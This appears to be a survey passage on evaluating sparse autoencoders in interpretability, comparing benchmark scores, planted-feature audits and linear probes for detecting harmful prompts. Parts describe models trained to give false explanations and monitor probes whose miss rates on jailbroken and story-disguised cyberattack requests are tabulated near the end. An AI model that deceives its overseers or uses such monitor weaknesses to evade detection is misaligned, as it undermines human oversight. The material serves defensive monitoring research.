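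If the biased classifier gets 60% right, a classifier trained on profession alone gets 90%, and removing the latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 75%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe per class, such as one per profession. It removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe, then measures how much that probe's accuracy drops, minus the average drop for the other probes. If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 5, the score is 0.15.

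Automated interpretation needs no labelled concepts. One language model describes a latent, and a second uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages will make the latent fire. Four are known to make it fire and ten are random. Always answering "no" would score about 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing related facts. For example, it copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact (cause) and success at preserving the related facts (isolation). An edit that did nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which averages to 0.5.

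The two remaining tests measure feature absorption and unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but they did best on five of the eight tests when between 40 and 200 latents were active. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretation for every kind of SAE, but it worsened absorption for all of them and SCR for most. Results also depended on the language model. Matryoshka SAEs had a clear lead on SCR with Gemma-2-2B but had no lead with the much smaller Pythia-160M.

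Karvonen and colleagues describe this as a gap between proxy metrics and practical performance, but most of their practical measures are also proxies. They also note that simpler methods beat SAEs on several tests. Unlearning is the closest to a task someone would want done, but Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for a worthwhile test on only one of the existing unlearning test sets. The results therefore show that the proxies disagree, but not which ones to trust.

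### Comparing the scores with planted features

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, covering five kinds of SAE at seven levels of sparsity, with 4,096 latents each. He assumed that each SAE would represent roughly the 4,096 most common of the 16,384 planted features. For sparse probing, he wrote 92 tasks. Some concern one feature ("is feature 1,347 active?"), and others combine two or three, since a human concept such as "the letter L" may really be "capital L or lowercase l". For TPP, he used 60 groups of four siblings from the feature hierarchy in place of professions. For SCR, he used 9 to 12 pairs of features that can occur together. He could not rebuild automated interpretation, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real model to edit.

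He also included tasks about features too rare for the SAEs to represent. A score that follows SAE quality on those tasks is probably measuring something else. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC, which measures how well the SAE's directions match the planted ones. The columns are $k$ = 1, 4 and 16 for sparse probing and $N$ = 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

| Test | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
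|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single represented features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of represented features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single unrepresented features | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, represented features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, unrepresented features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, represented features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing follows MCC on features the SAEs represent and mostly ignores the others, as a proxy should. But its scores saturate. With $k$ = 16, almost every trained SAE recognised single features with more than 99% accuracy, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can therefore identify a bad SAE but can't distinguish a decent one from a very good one. It also follows F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times, much less closely. On single features, its correlation with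 F1 was 0.31 at $k$ = 1 and −0.22 at $k$ = 16.

TPP showed no relation to MCC at its standard setting of $N$ = 10. The two were related at larger $N$, but more strongly for features the SAEs did not represent. Chanin suspects that TPP reflects some kind of mixing between common and rare features.

SCR did fairly well at its standard setting, also $N$ = 10, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At $N$ = 50 the correlation with MCC was already −0.31, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. This is probably because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the gender-like feature, so removing 50 latents also removes 49 others that may carry useful information. An SAE that spreads the feature over dozens of latents loses less of that information. Karvonen and colleagues based their main SCR results on $N$ = 20, where the correlation was still positive in a smaller set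 of Chanin's SAEs, so his audit does not overturn their finding about Matryoshka.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, but that would leave RAVEL as the only one of the six tests he audited that would detect a shuffled decoder. In another experiment, he shuffled the decoder of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that every latent fired exactly as before but wrote some other latent's direction. Such an SAE is useless for editing a model. Its sparse probing score barely moved (0.857 against 0.858) and its automated interpretation score stayed at 0.790, because both tests use only the encoder. MCC would not change either, since it depends only on the directions. The SCR score fell from 0.208 to −0.002 and the RAVEL score from 0.697 to 0.290.

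The fault also occurs in milder forms without shuffling. In Bal's tiny network, 17 of the 22 matching latents in a degraded SAE never fired when their feature was present, compared with two in the well-trained SAE. Bal then audited a published SAE for GPT-2 Small against 83 concepts. Only 7 concepts had a closely matching latent, and one of those latents failed to fire.

### Noise and scores that fall with training

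Each test contains random choices, such as which examples train the probe. Chanin ran every test five times on the same SAE to see how much its score moved. If one run has standard deviation $s$, two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor $\sqrt 2$ appears because both scores are noisy, and $t$ allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs. For a single latent, the threshold is 0.004 with sae-probes and 0.035 with the original sparse probing. It is 0.016 for automated interpretation and 0.031 for SCR. For TPP at its standard setting it works out at about 0.04, which is more than the average score of 0.025.

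These thresholds cover only the test's own randomness. Retraining the same SAE design from a different random start adds more. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs three times each and split the variation in each of 34 scores into design, training run and fluctuation between checkpoints. Design accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven scores, four of them reconstruction measures. For SCR and TPP at their standard settings and for single-latent sparse probing, a different design won in each round of training. As Chanin points out, that happens by chance about 38% of the time, so the split of the variation is better evidence.

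The tests also gave similar rankings only when the SAEs were very different. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 across BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 50 or 100 active latents, but 0.08 across the four similar Matryoshka designs. This matters because most papers on SAE design compare close variants.

Chanin then followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Reconstruction, sparse probing and automated interpretation improved throughout. TPP and SCR fell in all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. When it removed 10 ($N$ = 10), SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The simpler explanation is that the scores are flawed, since SCR and TPP also did badly on planted features. But the falling scores are not conclusive, because long training might make an SAE worse at keeping concepts apart.

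### How well partly random SAEs score

Korznikov and colleagues tested the benchmarks by looking for SAEs that score well without having learned the right features. They began with data containing 3,200 planted features. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found only 3. When the frequencies varied widely, these three kinds of SAE and TopK all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

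An SAE can reconstruct well without learning the right directions because it has so many to choose from. With 3,200 latents in a space of 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will come close to most activations, whatever the latents represent. Bal found something similar by changing only the number of active latents. His TopK SAEs with 13 active latents had about 1/34 of the reconstruction error of those with 4, but their recovery of the represented features was 11% rather than 100%.

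The evidence for TopK's large lead is weaker than the evidence that reconstruction fails as a measure. In Choi and colleagues' planted tests, TopK and BatchTopK recovered features about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again came first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best on the same planted data, but they did not test TopK. The two groups scored recovery slightly differently and used different training settings. Recovery scores evidently depend on how carefully the SAE was trained as well as on its design.

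Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions of their partly random SAEs on real language models. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training, so only the encoder learns. A frozen encoder keeps its random firing patterns, apart from the thresholds, while the decoder learns. A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The table shows the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

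| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The near-ties that Korznikov and colleagues emphasise involve different baselines. The frozen decoder almost matches the trained SAE on single-latent probing but falls well short on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of the 30 on RAVEL. Some of the other differences may also be real but not reach significance, because each SAE had only three training runs.

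The frozen decoder is also a weak control for sparse probing, because that test doesn't use the decoder and this SAE's encoder was trained freely. The frozen encoder is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.64 against 0.72, where guessing gives 0.50. In automated interpretation, only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues could answer that an encoder trained to work with random decoder directions has not learned the model's features either. That is a good point but an uncertain one, because such an encoder may still learn to respond to real concepts.

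Directions in the soft-frozen decoder can still turn by up to 37 degrees, because they only have to keep a cosine of 0.8 with their starting points. That is enough for a direction to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong match. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but a latent may be useful for editing a feature without matching it exactly. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with an initially perpendicular feature, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68.

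The near-ties on RAVEL at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B are even weaker evidence, because the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, hardly more than an edit that changes nothing would score.

Other experiments show that the tests can distinguish trained SAEs from completely random ones. Chanin built an SAE with random weights that fired as many latents as a trained one. Its sparse probing accuracy was 0.744, against 0.858 for the trained SAE, and its RAVEL score was 0.291 against 0.697. Its automated interpretation score was 0.694 against 0.790, and a judge who always answered "no" would get about 0.694. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with random weights. These SAEs did much worse on sparse probing and SCR than SAEs for the trained model. They did better on TPP, but Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP scores across models.

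The results from the frozen SAEs show that an SAE can get most of the way to a normal score while a large part of it stays at or near random values. They do not show that SAEs are no better than random. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation, not SAEs in general. They suggest that anyone who proposes a new SAE should also train the three handicapped versions and report the gap on each test.

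They also froze parts of TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, and the handicapped versions again scored close to the trained one. They conclude that TopK's advantage on planted features does not transfer to real activations. That may be right, but by their own argument these scores do not show whether an SAE has found real features. If so, the scores would not show an advantage in recovery even if TopK had one.

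### What a test of prediction needs

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs and assesses feature recovery, interpretability and usefulness separately. To find out whether one of these predicts another, a researcher has to measure both on the same methods and check whether the two measures rank the methods in the same order.

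The fewer methods a study compares, the stronger the rank correlation must be to reach statistical significance. Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders. If the two scores are unrelated, the chance of perfect agreement or perfect reversal is 2 in 120, or 1.7%. Swapping one pair of neighbours gives a rank correlation of 0.9, and the chance of a result at least that extreme in either direction is 10 in 120, or 8.3%. With five methods, only perfect agreement or perfect reversal passes a two-sided test at the 5% level, and with four, no result can pass. With ten methods a correlation of about 0.65 is enough, and with 35 about 0.33.

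Chanin's main results meet this standard, but some of his secondary ones do not. To test whether his findings held on other planted data, he changed how often features were active or how much their strength varied, and trained five SAEs on each version. The correlation between SCR and MCC was 0.90 on one version and −0.10 on another, a difference he considers too large to be noise. But when two scores are unrelated, correlations over five items have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation between sparse probing, which he recommends, and MCC ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 across the same versions. Five SAEs per version are too few to show whether SCR is unstable. Even his 35 SAEs are five designs at seven sparsity levels, so they give less evidence about which design is best than 35 separate designs would.

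Noise makes it harder still, because it shrinks the correlation that a study will observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

$R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences between methods. If recovery and usefulness have a true correlation of 0.8, and the scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the expected correlation between the scores is about $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.35} = 0.47$. A researcher needs about 10 methods for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.8, but about 33 for a correlation of 0.47. Repeating the noisier measurement four times and averaging the results would raise its reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the expected correlation to 0.60, provided the errors are independent.

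Reliability also depends on which methods are compared. Among Chanin's four similar Matryoshka designs, differences between designs explained 9% of the variation in SCR at SCR's standard setting. If that is roughly the score's reliability, even an error-free measure of usefulness that was perfectly related to what SCR measures would have a correlation of only about 0.3 with the score. A weak correlation among similar methods therefore doesn't prove that a score is useless. A strong correlation among very different methods can also mislead if another factor, such as sparsity, drives both scores.

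In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six sparsity levels on three language models. They compared each SAE's automated interpretation score with how well its latents could steer the model. A language model judged the steering by rating whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Kendall's τ, the share of SAE pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. At that value, the more interpretable of two of these SAEs would be the better one for steering about 65% of the time.

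For roughly normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.30 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.45. If both scores had a reliability of 0.7, the true correlation would be about 0.64, so the link may be stronger than measured. But part of the link comes from differences in sparsity. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the average τ dropped to 0.17 and its confidence interval included zero. The τ was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents, and slightly negative for those with 520 or more.

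They then kept only the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions. Steering improved a lot, and the correlation between steering and interpretability disappeared. Choosing the best latents may narrow the differences between SAEs, which would weaken any correlation. Still, someone who wants to steer a model would choose latents in a similar way, and the interpretability score of the whole SAE was little help for that.

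Reconstruction was no better at predicting performance on a task closer to safety. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 13 SAEs from the same layer of a Gemma model to make it resist prompts designed to get around its safety training. The paper found no consistent relation between sparsity or reconstruction error and how well an SAE kept the model both safe and useful. With 13 SAEs, a rank correlation below about 0.56 would not have been statistically significant, so a moderate relation could have gone undetected.

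Both of these studies test proxies. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing recovery itself with task success. The researchers trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input had ten fields, such as the level of oversight or an estimate of risk, and the rule depended on one to four of them. An AI agent saw ten inputs with a model's answers, and sometimes the output of one interpretability tool. It then wrote down its guess at the rule, which a second AI model used to predict the answers to 90 new inputs. Because the researchers knew which fields mattered, they could also check whether each tool's scores singled those fields out.

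Zhong and colleagues trained some of the models to explain their decisions honestly, some to give no explanation and some to give a false one. For models trained to explain honestly, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. For models trained to give false explanations or none, gradient-based methods, which measure how much each field affects the answer, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing (which maps how latents influence one another) did not reliably help. This may be because gradient scores tracked whether a field mattered to the decision, whereas the other tools' scores mostly reflected which field it was and its value.

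In this experiment, the tools that picked out the planted fields were the ones that helped, which is some of the most direct evidence that recovery and usefulness are correlated. But the task was to predict a planted rule that depends on those fields, so finding them was already a large part of the task. The comparison also covers only a few tool families. The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained before the rules were planted, and may have had no latents for those rules.

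Planted tests might also predict something more limited than a ranking, such as a specific failure. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) introduces planted benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can name and then use them to make a decision. The paper presents the benchmarks as a way to diagnose models, not to rank them. According to the paper, a finding should transfer only when the real task works in the same way. For example, results from tasks in which every condition must hold should apply to checking documents, where a single missing item makes the document invalid. By the same reasoning, finding feature absorption in planted data is a good reason to look for it in a language model whose features form a hierarchy, even if the planted data can't show which SAE will be most useful there.

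## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes in classifying prompts

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs, which it had spent much of 2024 on, could not beat linear probes at detecting prompts that ask for help with something harmful. The team chose this task to find out whether SAEs could beat a simple alternative. Companies that run chatbots want to detect these prompts, and people can label examples to check a classifier's answers. A linear probe is an obvious method for the task and takes little compute.

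### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested classifiers that used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. The classifiers had to recognise harmful intent even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts. It also turned some harmful prompts into harmless ones by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the text contains.

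The team cared most about out-of-distribution data, meaning prompts unlike those used in training. It collected 3,850 such prompts from other sources, including some that sound toxic but are not. The set also included two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks absent from the 4,046 training examples.

A dense probe, a linear probe that uses the whole activation, had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on out-of-distribution data. The SAE probes used only the $k$ latents that best separated the two classes. A probe on any single latent could not fit even the training set. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did noticeably worse on out-of-distribution ones. The team suspected that its SAEs lacked features specific to chat, so it trained them further on conversations, which closed about half of the gap.

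In another experiment, the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of the activation $h$. This probe can use every latent, so any drop in AUROC comes from what the SAE left out. AUROC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set. A drop of 0.048 from an AUROC of 0.999 means the probe misranks about 49 in every 1,000 harmful-harmless prompt pairs, instead of one.

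The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for telling the two classes apart seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that only Alpaca contained questions, so it removed this and other formatting differences before running the tests above. This presumably helped the dense probe too, since it would otherwise have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on new data.

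This experiment compares how well SAEs and linear probes classify prompts, and it doesn't measure whether either method recovers planted concepts. Probes had also beaten SAEs on the planted data of SynthSAEBench, but the training and test data there came from the same source. DeepMind's team had expected SAEs to win when the test data differed from the training data.

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs partly because of this test. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, unlearning and steering, and researchers kept finding problems such as feature absorption. The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and debugging, and moved on to model diffing, model organisms of deception and models that reason in writing before they answer.

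### Why the team expected SAEs to generalise better

A probe can learn chance patterns in its training set that disappear in any new sample, spurious correlations that hold for one kind of data but fail for another, or the true signal, which holds for both. A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, enough in principle to fit almost any labelling of 4,046 examples, even a random one, while an SAE probe with 20 latents has only 20 weights. If each latent stood for one concept, and harmful intent were a simple combination of a few concepts such as danger and violence, the SAE probe could learn little else.

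However, an SAE probe also starts with less information. Writing the activation as $h = \hat h + e$, where $e$ is the SAE's error, splits a dense probe's score into two parts:

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat h + w \cdot e.$$

The latents determine $\hat h$ but not $e$, so a probe on the latents cannot use $e$. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) suggest this loss as one reason the SAEs performed worse. Keeping only 20 latents discards still more information.

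The argument is a little weaker than it sounds, because a linear probe can't use all the information in $h$ either. A latent stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, which no linear function does, so a classifier using a few latents can sometimes separate prompts that a linear probe on $h$ cannot. This advantage could hardly have shown up on DeepMind's data, where a dense probe scored 0.999 and left almost no room for improvement.

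Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the result and guess that more than one is true. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely, or missed some of them. It may also represent spurious patterns as neatly as real ones, so that making a probe sparse would not favor the real ones. Better recovery would fix imprecise or missing latents, but it would not help if harmful intent is inherently complicated or if the SAE has correctly found a feature that is spurious for this task.

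### Adding SAEs to a set of baselines

One task may have suited SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a headline made the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

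If researchers try many SAEs and report the one that does best on the test data, luck alone will make SAEs look good. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. They trained five standard classifiers on the activations, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and a small neural network, and picked the one with the best AUROC on separate validation data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and picked again. The gain from having SAEs is

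$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice with SAEs}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice without}).$$

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The researcher would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score and lose 0.02 on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, but hoped SAEs would help when a dense probe is hard to train. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, and in another experiment made one class as rare as 5%. The procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but the average gain was about zero. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because mislabeled validation data is unreliable for choosing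 probes, they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression in this experiment, and again found no benefit from the SAE.

Eight tasks tested distribution shift, using test prompts that differed from the training prompts, for example in language. Logistic regression generalised better overall than the SAE probes. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a latent that fires on mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. A language model also ranked latents by relevance so that those that looked spurious could be removed. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. The larger problem was latents whose labels fit the task but which detected a narrower concept than the labels suggested. Without planted features,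 nobody can tell whether the SAE split a general concept or the model has a separate feature for the English phrase.

The comparison is slightly biased towards the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there on average. If a concept is only weakly represented at that layer, a dense probe can combine many weak signals of it, but a probe limited to a few latents cannot. Trying several layers per task would be fairer, though it would probably not reverse the result.

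They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEs clearly improved at reconstruction over that period, so this is further evidence that reconstruction predicts usefulness poorly.

A team at Anthropic had earlier found a small advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Its probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When they tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks that SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline read the whole prompt as well, with an attention probe:

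$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and the learned vector $v$ determines what the probe detects in those tokens. With this baseline available, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent advantage in this study came from a weak baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing every disagreement in this literature to pooling, since the studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and models.

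### When linear probes fail on new combinations

Linear probes have their own weakness, which is that they can misread a known concept when it appears in a new combination with others. Planted data makes this easy to see, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests classifiers on such combinations. If a model had no more concepts than dimensions, each concept could have an independent direction, and a linear probe could read any of them regardless of which others were present. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be independent, and a probe that works on some combinations may fail on others.

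Suppose three concepts have directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that they add up to zero. Some training examples contain the first two concepts, which gives the activation $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, and the others contain the last two, which gives $-d_1$. A linear probe for the first concept puts its boundary halfway between these two points. A combination not seen in training, the first concept with the third, gives $-d_2$, which is equally far from both points. It therefore lies on the boundary, and the probe classifies it no better than chance.

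SAEs also failed in the paper's experiments, but sparse coding, which searches for the best strengths for each activation separately, recovered the concepts. In the example above, it would find that only $d_1$ and $d_3$, with positive strengths, can produce $-d_2$.

This example is a good reason to doubt that linear probes always generalise well, but a weak reason to expect sparse coding to beat them on real prompts. It fits three concepts into two dimensions, whereas a real model has thousands of dimensions, so its directions can overlap less. ConSDL uses the same kind of search, and although it did well on planted features, it classified real text no better than TopK.

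### Finding spurious correlations without an SAE

Both teams found SAEs useful for spotting faults in datasets, which are not obvious from a dense probe's thousands of weights. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether finding such faults required an SAE. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. When the researchers ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

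In a second case, the SAE has a small advantage. CoLA is a well-known collection of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA marks as grammatical. A vote of three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from CoLA's labels 25% of the time. Logistic regression also exposed wrongly labelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on them, which makes it useful for checking the labels. The two methods were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

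SAEs may also be better when a dataset has several faults. The text that scores highest on a dense probe mainly shows the strongest pattern the probe has learned, while an SAE lists many patterns separately. SAEs are quicker to use because public websites already list latents with their labels, though neither study measured how much time this saves.

### Would a perfect SAE have done better?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to DeepMind's reading of its results. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had argued that out-of-distribution probing tests two of the original hopes for SAEs, that they would represent concepts crisply and decompose activations completely. Marks replied that even an SAE with a complete set of perfectly clear latents might not make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers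 generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

Marks does not count a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction, so he saw the result as evidence against interpretability more broadly. He argued that a fairer test would let a person read the latents' labels and decide which latents the classifier may use, because then the person's understanding would contribute to the classification.

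Nanda answered that this was one of many results that changed his mind. He would have been content if the SAEs had come close to the probes, but he took the large gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. If harmful intent is not one of the model's own concepts, an SAE that correctly leaves it out is still of little use to someone who has to detect it.

Another reader of the DeepMind post expanded on that last possibility, suggesting that the model's concept of harm may overlap closely but not perfectly with the dataset's definition. A sparse probe would then use the model's concept and perform worse than a dense probe fitted to the dataset. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse, because the model's concept is then the one that matters.

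Marks is right about what the experiment shows about recovery, and Nanda is right about what it shows about usefulness. For example, if a label depended on 40 concepts, a probe restricted to 20 perfect latents would miss half of them, while a dense probe could use them all. Planted data could help settle how often this happens, because a perfect SAE exists for such data. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and they similarly propose testing this on models trained on board games, whose features are known.

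### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues think the negative results all come from tasks that start from a concept somebody has already named, such as detecting harmful intent or steering a model towards a topic. One can collect labelled examples of such a concept or write a prompt. They argue that SAEs should do better when the researcher is trying to find out what the concept is.

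Their main example is a method for finding out what makes people click on headlines. Movva and co-workers, who developed it, train an SAE on numerical summaries of the headlines, select the latents that predict clicks, and have a language model describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about surprise attract more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

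Another example comes from Anthropic's study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets, which used a close relative of SAEs. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line. The model then ended the second line with "rabbit". Changing the latents changed how the line ended, which is good evidence that the model plans its rhymes ahead. A researcher who had not thought of planning would have had no reason to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point.

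A latent too inaccurate for monitoring can still be good enough for discovery, because once a researcher has used it to form a hypothesis, they can label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

This makes discovery the most promising use of SAEs, but they still need to be compared with simpler methods, as they were in the headline study. In the auditing games of Sheshadri and colleagues, which also ask for an unknown concept, SAEs helped the agent find the bias against AI regulation, but prefilling helped more. Marks mentions that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in an auditing game of his own. He also doubts that discovery is the main reason to want interpretability, putting its share of the expected value at about 35%. He sees more value in "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". For example,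 it may be very hard to collect examples that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what its user believes. A commenter replied that people could usually create such data with enough effort.

### Judging research by proxy tasks

By December 2025, DeepMind's team had turned the lesson into a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks researchers to pick a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. Success on the task should convince a sceptic that the goal is closer. The team thinks it wasted much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, because nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would let people do. It learned more from a few tests on tasks than from that work.

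The essay supports using planted ground truth for some purposes but not others. One of its examples of a good proxy task is extracting a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model. But it advises against using toy models and purpose-built model organisms for open-ended exploration, since a researcher could easily study quirks that exist nowhere else. It also warns that people can overfit to a proxy task. For example, a lie detector that catches only a model writing "I should lie now" would score perfectly on an easy benchmark but miss a model that lies more carefully.

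One person who replied to the essay objected that people can rarely foresee what a scientific breakthrough will be good for, and asked how Newton or Darwin would have justified their work in this way. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believes that too many already do. For this section's question the policy seems sound, because a claim that a method is useful has to be tested on a task at some point. But the tasks also need scrutiny. The essay cites an exception to the negative results, a study in which SAEs were better classifiers of personal data than the alternatives, except when all the text was in English.

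### Probes as production monitors

DeepMind's test with harmful prompts was also a proxy task, and later work at the company shows what that test missed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's alarm threshold on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. The table gives percentages on the test data. For the disguised attacks, another model rewrote each request as part of a story.

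| Classifier | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks with known jailbreaks | Missed disguised attacks | False alarms on very long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
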